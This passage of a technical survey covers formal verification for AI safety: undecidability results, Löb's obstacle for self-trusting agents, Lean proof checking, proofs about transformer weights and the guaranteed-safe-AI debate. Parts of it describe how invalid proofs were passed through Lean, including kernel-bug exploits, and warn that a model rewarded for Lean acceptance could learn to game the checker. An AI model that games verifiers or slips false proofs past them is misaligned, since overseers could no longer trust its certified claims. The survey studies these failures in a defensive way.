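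Some individual programs are hard to verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, although no counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18. But a backup agent has no reason to make its actions depend on a search like this.

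### Building from verified parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept Rice's theorem but argue that developers don't have to verify arbitrary systems. Developers can start with a few parts proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems, all provably aligned. Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps, so that another program can judge its output.

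If each part of a system always stops, a finite number of them run in sequence will stop too. For example, one layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers does too. Other properties don't carry over as easily. Suppose one component reads confidential files and sends its results only to other components, while another publishes whatever it receives. Each can meet its own specification, but together they publish the files.

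Melo and colleagues also suggest that a system's alignment becomes decidable if the system is guaranteed to stop, but its inputs need a size limit as well. For example, a program might receive a number n, run M for n steps, and delete a backup if M has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is safe for every n exactly when M never stops, so deciding whether it is safe would require deciding whether M ever stops. If inputs are limited to L bits, a checker can try all 2^L of them, as Melo and colleagues propose for ordinary neural networks, though they acknowledge that this is intractable. At 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, there are more than 10^90 possible inputs.

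Their most practical proposal is a filter in which a judge program checks each input and output. If the judge rejects them, the system returns an output that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that the judge approves whatever the system returns, so nobody has to analyse the network. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock is a more elaborate version of this idea.

A filter depends on its judge, however, and a judge that sees only one input and one output can't test every alignment property. If an agent acts many times in a loop, outputs that are harmless individually may do damage together. Melo and colleagues recognise that a loop can break their guarantees, and suggest a counter that eventually forces the agent to stop. Honesty is harder to test, because two weather reporters may give the same answer to the same question although only one of them believes it. The judge has to treat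 both answers alike unless it also receives the reporters' beliefs.

### Three impossibility papers from 2026

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that a verifier can't be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), general (it covers all inputs and recognises every aligned system) and tractable (its running time grows only polynomially) all at once. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems on finite hardware and systems that rewrite themselves. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run.

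| Result | Main premises | Conclusion | Does it limit proofs about one given system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal: trilemma | Inputs are unlimited, the verifier uses finitely many tests, and alignment can differ between networks that compute the same function | No verifier is sound, general and tractable | Only if the verifier has nothing but test results |
| Gumbau Mezquita: finite hardware | The requirement can be any first-order formula and must hold in every finite structure | No procedure decides all such requirements | No |
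| Gumbau Mezquita: self-modification | The rule for modifying programs makes at least one safe program unsafe | No procedure decides, for every program, whether modification leaves its safety status unchanged | No |
| Pérez-Acle: rulebooks | Programs can express any computation, without a time limit, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check | No rulebook certifies exactly the safe programs | No, but every sound rulebook misses some particular safe program |

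Agarwal's argument combines three results whose premises appear to conflict. To use Rice's theorem, Agarwal treats alignment as a property of the function that a network computes. Another part of the argument requires two networks that compute the same function but differ in alignment. No property can meet both conditions. Agarwal obtains such pairs by reordering a network's hidden neurons and rearranging the weights to match. But the two networks then give the same output for every input, so they can't behave differently after deployment. They could differ in alignment only if alignment depended on something besides behaviour, and then Rice's theorem wouldn't apply.

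Checking a simple requirement exactly is NP-complete for common feedforward networks, so no known method is fast in every case, although existing tools handle networks of moderate size. Finite testing can't settle what happens on infinitely many inputs or what an agent's goals are, but it can support a statistical claim. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs chosen the same way is below about 0.1%.

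Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine M, one can write a formula that describes a complete run of M and that some finite structure satisfies exactly when M halts. A procedure that decided which formulas hold in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that checking one finite machine is possible in principle, but that a guarantee for all possible finite hardware is not. The second conclusion goes too far, because a developer needs a guarantee for only one formula, and one formula can have a proof that covers every size. For example, the argument about cancelling coins proves that the dining cryptographers' protocol works for any number of cryptographers.

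The theorem about self-modification applies Rice's theorem to the property "modification leaves this program's safety status unchanged". Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next modification. The paper's own example contradicts this inference. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modified program answers no input except possibly 0. A procedure that always outputs "it will be unsafe" is therefore right about every safe program. The undecidability comes entirely from programs whose present safety is unknown.

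A system can keep changing without losing its certificate, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's claim. An agent that adds an entry to a phone book every day computes a different function each day, but a simple induction can show that it never deletes a backup. If the supervised system supplies proofs, the kernel of a theorem prover can supervise it, since a small program can check proofs about very complicated programs. This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's other argument, that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI and therefore raises the same problem again.

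### What a gatekeeper can certify

Pérez-Acle allows a rulebook to certify a program only with finite evidence that a machine can check. If a program performs a forbidden action, a record of the run up to that moment is enough to prove it, but no finite record of a run shows that a program will never perform the action.

A finite record of a program's output may neither prove nor disprove that the program preserves confidentiality. Suppose a published report must be the same whichever of two secrets the program holds. Two reports that agree so far may differ later. If one is shorter, its program may have stopped, which would mean the reports differ, or it may just be slow. A requirement to answer every request has the same problem, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests and can't show that a missing answer will never come.

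Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a requirement on visible behaviour exactly when some finite record settles it and a machine can list the records that do. Developers can use this when they write requirements. For example, "the agent publishes a signed statement before its first action" is easier to certify than "the agent never acts improperly", because once the agent has met the first requirement, nothing it does later can change that.

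Every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program. For any such rulebook, one can write a program q that searches for evidence by which the rulebook certifies q as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook certified q, the search would succeed and q would be unsafe, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies q, which means the search never succeeds, q never performs the forbidden action, and q is safe. The program q is longer than the rulebook's verifier by only a roughly constant amount.

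If every program must stop within a time limit, safety is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. However, a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and, if the verdict arrives before the limit, do the opposite of what it predicts. A gatekeeper that is always right therefore needs about as long as the limit on some programs.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none of any length. Hard cases were rare among random programs, but this is little evidence about programs that an AI writes to get past a gatekeeper. A practical gatekeeper can reject every program it cannot prove safe, as the verifier for Linux kernel extensions does. This excludes some safe programs but admits no unsafe ones.

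### The knower paradox

The program q causes trouble by referring to itself, and sentences about knowledge can do this too. Epistemic logic puts the operator K in front of a formula. An agent that reads text might instead need a predicate, "is known", which applies to sentences. Logicians can number sentences and use arithmetic to build ones that refer to themselves. Let D be the sentence "D is not known", and assume two laws:

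- Truth: if a sentence is known, it is true.
- Necessitation: if someone can prove a sentence from these laws, it is known.

The laws contradict each other:

1. Suppose that D is known. By the truth law, D is true.
2. If D is true, D is not known, which contradicts line 1. So D is not known.
3. "D is not known" is D itself, so lines 1 and 2 prove D.
4. By necessitation, D is known, which contradicts line 2.

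This is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Epistemic logic avoids it because a formula can't contain itself. S5 has both laws and is consistent. In a shallow embedding, a user can write the equation D = ¬K D, but the argument then shows only that no proposition satisfies it.

The drawback is that K applies to a sentence's meaning, not its wording. An ordinary epistemic formula can't express "the agent knows every sentence in this file" if the file may contain any sentence of the language, including sentences about the agent's own knowledge. Agents that reason about their own proofs need such statements.

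*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that S4, S5 and KD45 all become inconsistent when their languages allow such self-reference. KD45 is the surprising case because it is a logic of belief and doesn't have the truth law. Its contradiction comes from Löb's theorem (1955).

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let □p mean "S proves p". Löb's theorem states that if S proves □p → p, then S proves p. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

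- If S proves p, then S proves □p.
- S proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- S proves □p → □□p.

These correspond to necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. Now suppose that S proves □p → p. Self-reference supplies a sentence L for which S proves L ↔ (□L → p), so L amounts to "if S proves L, then p". S can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → p), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → p)), from line 1 by the first fact.
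3. □L → □(□L → p), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □L → (□□L → □p), from line 3 by distribution again.
5. □L → □p, from line 4, because □L implies □□L.
6. □L → p, from line 5 and the assumption □p → p.
7. L, from line 6 and the definition of L.
8. □L, from line 7 by the first fact.
9. p, from lines 6 and 8.

So S can prove "if S proves p, then p is true" only when it can already prove p. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out how strange this is for a conjecture that might be false. Even if Goldbach's conjecture were false, it would seem harmless for S to prove "if S proves the conjecture, it is true". But if S proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the false conjecture.

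Let p be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □p → p means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also can't prove in general that what it proves is true. Belief in KD45 obeys the three facts that Löb's theorem relies on, and KD45's law against believing contradictions is □p → p for a contradictory p, so adding self-reference makes the logic inconsistent.

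None of this is evidence that S's proofs are unreliable. A stronger system can prove S sound by using an assumption that S lacks. If Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency from Lean's own axioms, but people can have other good reasons to trust it.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length, and it also has a helpful consequence. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When the opponent is a copy of the program, it is provable that if such a proof exists, the program finds it and cooperates. This again has the form □p → p, so by Critch's theorem the proof exists for large enough k, and both copies cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves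 a weaker form of one of Critch's assumptions, about how long it takes S to verify its own proofs, and shows that the weaker form is enough for the result.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what Löb's theorem means for an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it is building a more capable agent with the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent must prove □p → p for statements it hasn't yet proved, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

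The agent could give its successor a weaker proof system and prove that system sound, but the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor search for proofs but not act. The original agent then has to approve only particular actions, which is easier, but it can't delegate decisions.

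Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented part of a solution in HOL4, a theorem prover whose logic is close to Isabelle/HOL's. They worked with a copy of HOL formalised inside HOL itself. An earlier theorem established that anything provable in this inner logic is true in all of its models. They constructed a model in which each inner formula they needed means the same as its counterpart in the outer logic. So if one of these formulas is provable in the inner logic, its counterpart can be proved in the outer logic.

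This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because the outer logic also assumes the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by the ordinary ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. The inner proofs can't use this assumption, so a stronger system is proving a weaker one reliable.

Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The argument runs as follows:

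1. The system accepts version v only with a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested large cardinals implies Safe(t, v).
2. From the existence of that proof, the outer logic concludes that t + 1 nested cardinals imply Safe(t, v).
3. If the first version is safe until its first update, it is therefore safe for t + 1 updates, provided there are t + 1 nested cardinals.

Each replacement uses one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so every version can impose the same condition on the next. A guarantee for any number of updates requires t nested cardinals for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study, would imply this.

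The implementation automates the reasoning but doesn't include a working self-replacing system. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, said the next goal was to build toy agents that reason in this way. It also reported that the implementation ran into difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory. The theorem prover Milawa takes a different approach. Users can replace its proof checker if they prove that the new one accepts only statements the old one could already prove. This requires no new trust, but it doesn't allow an upgrade to a stronger logic.

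Later work has moved from proof to probability, where Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, including one that chooses a complete policy in advance. If utility depends only on the policy's effective behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, because some policy without self-modification has the same effective behaviour and therefore the same utility.

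Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything at once never has to trust a later decision. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they have to assume that its choices don't undermine each other, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that the agent has no reason to change, which could also be true of an agent with bad goals.

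*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system which makes revisable estimates could trust itself without meeting Löb's obstacle. Evidence that a good argument exists could change the system's estimate before anyone finds the argument. Current self-improving coding agents choose their successors by testing them. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on coding benchmarks doesn't reliably match its potential for further self-improvement.

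### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply self-reference to AI systems that verify programs. They use these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

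They prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted to be accurate, and solve every problem that people can solve. In the simplest case, the system A always answers eventually and doesn't act at random. Consider a program that asks A whether the program itself will stop. If A answers "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate A can't answer "yes", because that answer would be wrong, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this proof, and so can solve a problem that A can't.

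The definitions are strict, as Panigrahy and Sharan emphasise. A system that could verify every useful program would still fall short of "human level" because of one contrived program. A human expert would also fail on a program that consulted the expert and did the opposite of what the expert said.

The comparison also gives people a premise that A doesn't have, namely that A is accurate. A could prove "if A is accurate, the program stops", but to drop the condition it would have to establish its own accuracy. If A is inaccurate, people's conclusion that the program stops may be false, because A might answer "yes" and the program would then run forever.

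Relaxing the definition of accuracy doesn't remove the problem entirely. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that state probabilities and need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If such a system always finishes its calculation, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, yet the system must abstain on it. An improved system could handle that program, but it would have to abstain on a new program that consults the improved system.

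Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to each accurate verifier individually, since for each one there is a program it can't verify. But it limits only what A can establish about programs that depend on A's answers. It doesn't prevent people with other tools from proving things about A.

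## From a checked theorem to a running system

General impossibility theorems don't stop anyone from proving that one particular backup agent deletes only when it knows the operator has approved. Suppose Lean has accepted that theorem. To conclude that the agent on the company's servers behaves this way, the developer also needs the following to be true:

- The proof has no missing steps and uses only axioms that people accept.
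- Lean accepted the proof because it is correct, not because of a bug.
- The theorem's premises can all be true together, and they are true of this agent.
- The words "deletes", "knows" and "approved" have suitable definitions.
- The model includes everything the running system can do.

Any of these can fail while Lean still marks the theorem as proved.

### Missing steps and added axioms

While drafting, a Lean user can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean treats the missing step as an axiom. When the kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows a blue double tick beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the tick means that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The tick therefore appears even if the proof relies on a lemma that contains `sorry`.

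Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are part of Lean's standard logic. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a missing step, and any other axiom is usually an assumption somebody added. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) allows that adding an axiom may be reasonable if it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

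The security firm Trail of Bits found a way to get blue ticks for a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. As Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains, the trick uses native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and trusts the result. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string. If someone asked for one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The "proof" is:

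1. By the definition, the piece is empty.
2. By native evaluation, the same piece contains text.
3. So an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.
4. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly here. Native evaluation adds its own axiom, so anyone who ran `#print axioms` would have seen a fourth axiom listed. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

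### Provers under attack

Mathematicians write invalid proofs by accident, but a language model might learn to get them past Lean if developers reward the model whenever Lean accepts its proofs. The danger is greater if an AI system writes the proof of its own honesty.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Lean is also a programming language, so a file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Such a program could change how Lean reads a later statement, or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The reference therefore recommends stricter checks for riskier proofs:

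| Check | What it does | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick | Shows that the kernel accepted a proof | The authors of imported files left no missing steps and added no bad axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals missing steps and added axioms, including those in imported files | The authors of imported files are honest |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Nobody has corrupted the stored files or changed how Lean reads the statement |
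| comparator | Builds the proof in an isolated environment, then checks that it proves the exact statement in a separate trusted file | The isolation, comparator itself, Lean's logic and kernel, and whoever wrote the statement |

Researchers found two bugs in Lean's kernel in July 2026. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use it to prove anything, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe from it. The other bug was worse because an attacker could exploit it even against comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

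Ramana Kumar had used the second bug, with AI assistance, to produce a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The Lean developers explain how the disproof worked in their account of the bug, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A Lean data type can have a parameter that none of its values use. In certain nested definitions, the kernel generated a helper type that omitted the unused parameter. The kernel therefore never checked what the parameter was, and the bogus proof hid a nonsensical term there.

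A second, independently written kernel called nanoda did check that parameter, but an older version of it failed to check a different detail. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

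A second kernel still helps a lot, since an attacker then needs two different bugs at the same time. Lean's instructions for comparator now include an option to run nanoda as well. In December 2025 Rute wrote that cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks had been rare. A developer who uses up-to-date versions of both kernels has more reason to worry about a true theorem that is badly stated than about a false one.

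### Premises that nothing satisfies

"If A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible. Rute mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one simple way to make a worthless proof look convincing. In Lean, a user can declare assumptions at the top of a file, and these become premises of the theorems below that use them. Suppose the user assumes that only the operator can send approval messages, and also that an attacker, who isn't the operator, sends one. These assumptions contradict each other, so any statement about the backup agent follows from them. `#print axioms` doesn't reveal the problem because it lists the axioms a proof uses, not the theorem's premises.

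The remedy is to prove that at least one example satisfies all the premises. For the backup agent, the system with the runs Delivered, Lost and Refused would be such an example. Jensen's framework for GOAL agents requires such a proof, and in Isabelle, Nitpick can search for an example automatically.

A theorem's premises may be consistent but still false of the deployed system. Lean4Agent, for example, assumes that a language model can do each step of its plan. The premises may also be the hard part of the argument, as in Mason and Anand's proofs, which assume that a supervisor sees the same thing whether an answer is right or invented.

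A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. An agent that never deletes anything satisfies the requirement to delete only when it knows of an approval, so the developer should also prove that the agent does delete in some runs.

### Lean definitions of "aligned" preferences

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the expected-utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The theorem says that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Li gives detailed proofs of this part. Satisfying the axioms does not make an agent safe, because an agent that wants a catastrophe can also satisfy them.

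The section "Formal Foundations for AI Alignment" introduces `AlignedAIPreferences`, a Lean structure, which is a definition that lists the fields an object must have. Li's safety statements are fields of this structure, so they are assumptions about whatever someone calls aligned, not theorems about any AI system. This can be a reasonable way to write a specification, since anyone who applies it to a system must prove those statements. But the fields as printed don't mean what Li says they mean.

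One field is supposed to ensure that the AI avoids catastrophic outcomes. Abridged, it is:

```
isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

In words, if lottery p gives a catastrophe x any chance of happening, then the AI considers some lottery q at least as good as p. But any lottery is at least as good as itself, so q can be p, and every agent meets the condition, including one that values only catastrophes. Requiring q to be strictly better than p would exclude that agent, but it would still admit one that rates catastrophe at 9, doing nothing at 0, and some outcome it can never reach at 10.

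Another field is supposed to make the AI respect human preferences:

```
(∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
```

Li explains that if humans prefer p to everything they prefer q to, the AI should prefer p to q, but the code swaps p and q in the condition. Suppose humans would rather keep a backup than lose it. Then they also prefer keeping it to anything they consider worse than losing it. With "lose" as p and "keep" as q, the code's condition is true, so the AI must consider losing the backup at least as good as keeping it. If human preferences also follow expected utility, an AI that satisfies this field either is indifferent between all lotteries or ranks them in exactly the opposite order to humans.

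The code on learning from human preferences declares an axiom that if a reward model fits a nonempty dataset with no direct contradictions, the model's preferences are complete and transitive. But the structure for reward models calculates preferences from a utility function only by default, so a user can replace them with any relation. Suppose a dataset contains only "a is preferred to b", where a and b are different lotteries, and a model's preference relation contains only that same comparison. The model fits the data, but its preferences aren't complete, because they don't even rank b as equal to itself. The axiom therefore contradicts the definitions, and anyone who uses it can prove anything. Li could have avoided the axiom by always calculating preferences from the utility function, since comparisons between numbers are complete and transitive.

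The code for safe exploration also assumes its safety guarantee by including it as a field. The function that should construct a utility function is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. Nearby comments show utilities of 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft shares, which the function could not have produced.

The expected-utility theorem doesn't depend on the faulty definitions or the axiom, so these problems don't cast doubt on it. They do show why a reader has to test a definition on an example instead of relying on the comment above it. Testing the first field on an agent that values catastrophes highly takes about a minute.

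### Parts of the system outside the proof

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This alone is a weak specification, because a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The other proofs cover the compression format.

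*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. A Claude agent did this without access to the theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

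- The part that reads ZIP archives trusted the file size written in the archive. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The Lean runtime, a layer of C++ code that Lean programs run on, could reserve too little memory. An array of n bytes needs 24 + n bytes of space, but numbers on the machine start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes and then allowed the program to write past the end.

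The proofs were correct and useful, but they assumed that the runtime worked. A proof can also rely on a wrong model of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change, which can't happen in a model where memory changes only when a program writes to it.

With enough work, engineers can extend a proof to cover more of a running system. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine keeps the data of different cloud customers separate. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the engine's formal proof has about a quarter of a million lines, much of which specify the processor, the code and the security properties. The same article says that the developers of the seL4 microkernel have observed no bugs in the verified parts, although they still test the unverified parts and some assumptions that nobody can formalise.

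A model of the backup agent has to include the operator and possible attackers as well as the processor and code. The operator might approve a deletion by mistake, and an attacker might steal the operator's password. If the model leaves out runs in which these things happen, the agent seems to know more than it does.

### Proofs about network weights

The developer of an agent built on a trained network would also like to prove something about the network itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer had one layer and 8,320 weights, and had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

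Running a transformer on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the transformers solve the task. A transformer gives each number in its input some attention, and numbers with more attention influence the output more. Here, attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so 50 gets about 140 times as much attention as 46. The transformer then copies the number with the most attention.

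Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result of the calculation is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

| Proof | What the calculation covers | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Inputs with at most three different numbers | About 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
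| Sub-cubic | Groups of such inputs, assuming the worst case in each group | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof works because of how attention averages over the input. For example, if the transformer gives the correct output on every input made from 50, 40 and 12 and every input made from 50, 40 and 31, it is also correct on the input 50, 12, 31, 40. Reasoning this way reduces the work by a factor of about four million.

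Further simplifications lowered the guarantee to as little as 28%, and in some cases to practically nothing. The main obstacle was small errors the researchers couldn't explain. Suppose a correct answer wins by 3 points, and five parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 1 point. The errors may nearly always cancel, but a proof that doesn't include the reason they cancel has to allow for a total error of 5. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

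*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends this work to a type of layer that the transformers above lacked. It studies the layer in networks that add numbers the way a clock adds hours. Earlier researchers had described what this layer computes but not how. The paper explains how and supports its explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a test of how well researchers understand a network, because a more accurate explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

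Gross and colleagues ran their calculations as ordinary numerical code, not in a theorem prover. *TorchLean* (2026) brings this kind of work into Lean. Users define a network in Lean, which then checks bounds from outside tools against the same definition that the software runs. The fast arithmetic routines used at run time remain unverified.

A language model such as gpt-oss-20b has over two million times as many weights as these transformers. The guarantees are also weak for a safety claim, since an accuracy of at least 95.31% allows mistakes on about 790,000 inputs. An attacker would look for these inputs.

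These theorems are also about outputs, not beliefs. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is easy to define. Under the possible-worlds definition, if the local state includes all four numbers, the transformer knows which is the largest, even before training and when it gives the wrong answer. To prove that the transformer believes 50 is the largest number, someone would have to say which pattern of activations counts as that belief. The attention pattern is a candidate, but the accuracy proof doesn't show that it is a belief.

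### Faster proofs and the work of specification

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, examined the proof and said it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the result reveals a great deal about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

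Writing proofs about software has become faster too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Claude to write a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The article also reports a 39,000-line proof about a programming language, written in less than a month.

All these projects started with a clear idea of what to prove. People don't need to read most of what the agents wrote, because the kernel checks it, but somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading one line about whole numbers, but there are no agreed definitions to read for "this model is honest".

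The evidence supports the view that specification becomes the main difficulty for ordinary software. The archive bug in lean-zip occurred where nobody had written a specification, and much of Amazon's proof consists of specifications. AI can help write these, but a kernel can't check whether a definition matches what people want, as Li's code illustrates.

Trained networks present another difficulty besides specification. Gross and colleagues had a perfect one-line specification and still couldn't find a proof that was both short and tight. Agents that write Lean faster don't remove this obstacle if no short proof exists. Also, mathematicians had already published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when AI agents formalised it, but nobody has an informal proof that a language model is honest.

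### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to build AI systems that come with proofs of safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). The following year, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their plan has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
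- a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm. Faster proof-writing makes the verifier easier to build but helps much less with the world model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticises the reliance on a world model. He argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve physical and biological systems too complicated to model accurately. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful would seem to require a model of what every possible sequence does in a human body. A proof about a physical system also needs its starting conditions, which nobody can measure completely.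 In his view, more capable AI won't solve this soon, because the problem is a lack of knowledge about the world, not a lack of skill at writing proofs.

Defenders of guaranteed safety reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers design bridges using cautious assumptions about wind and steel, without simulating every atom. A world model can likewise allow more behaviour than is physically possible, so that a proof about the model also covers the real world. The specification can also be narrower. For example, it could require a synthesiser to refuse any sequence that lacks a valid digital signature from a regulator. That requirement concerns software and cryptography, not the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro also want secure hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it.

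These replies are convincing for devices with a simple rule. They don't fully answer Dickson, because the narrower specification leaves the biological question to the regulator, who may approve a harmful sequence by mistake. Hardware that detects tampering also needs a physical model of how someone might tamper with it.

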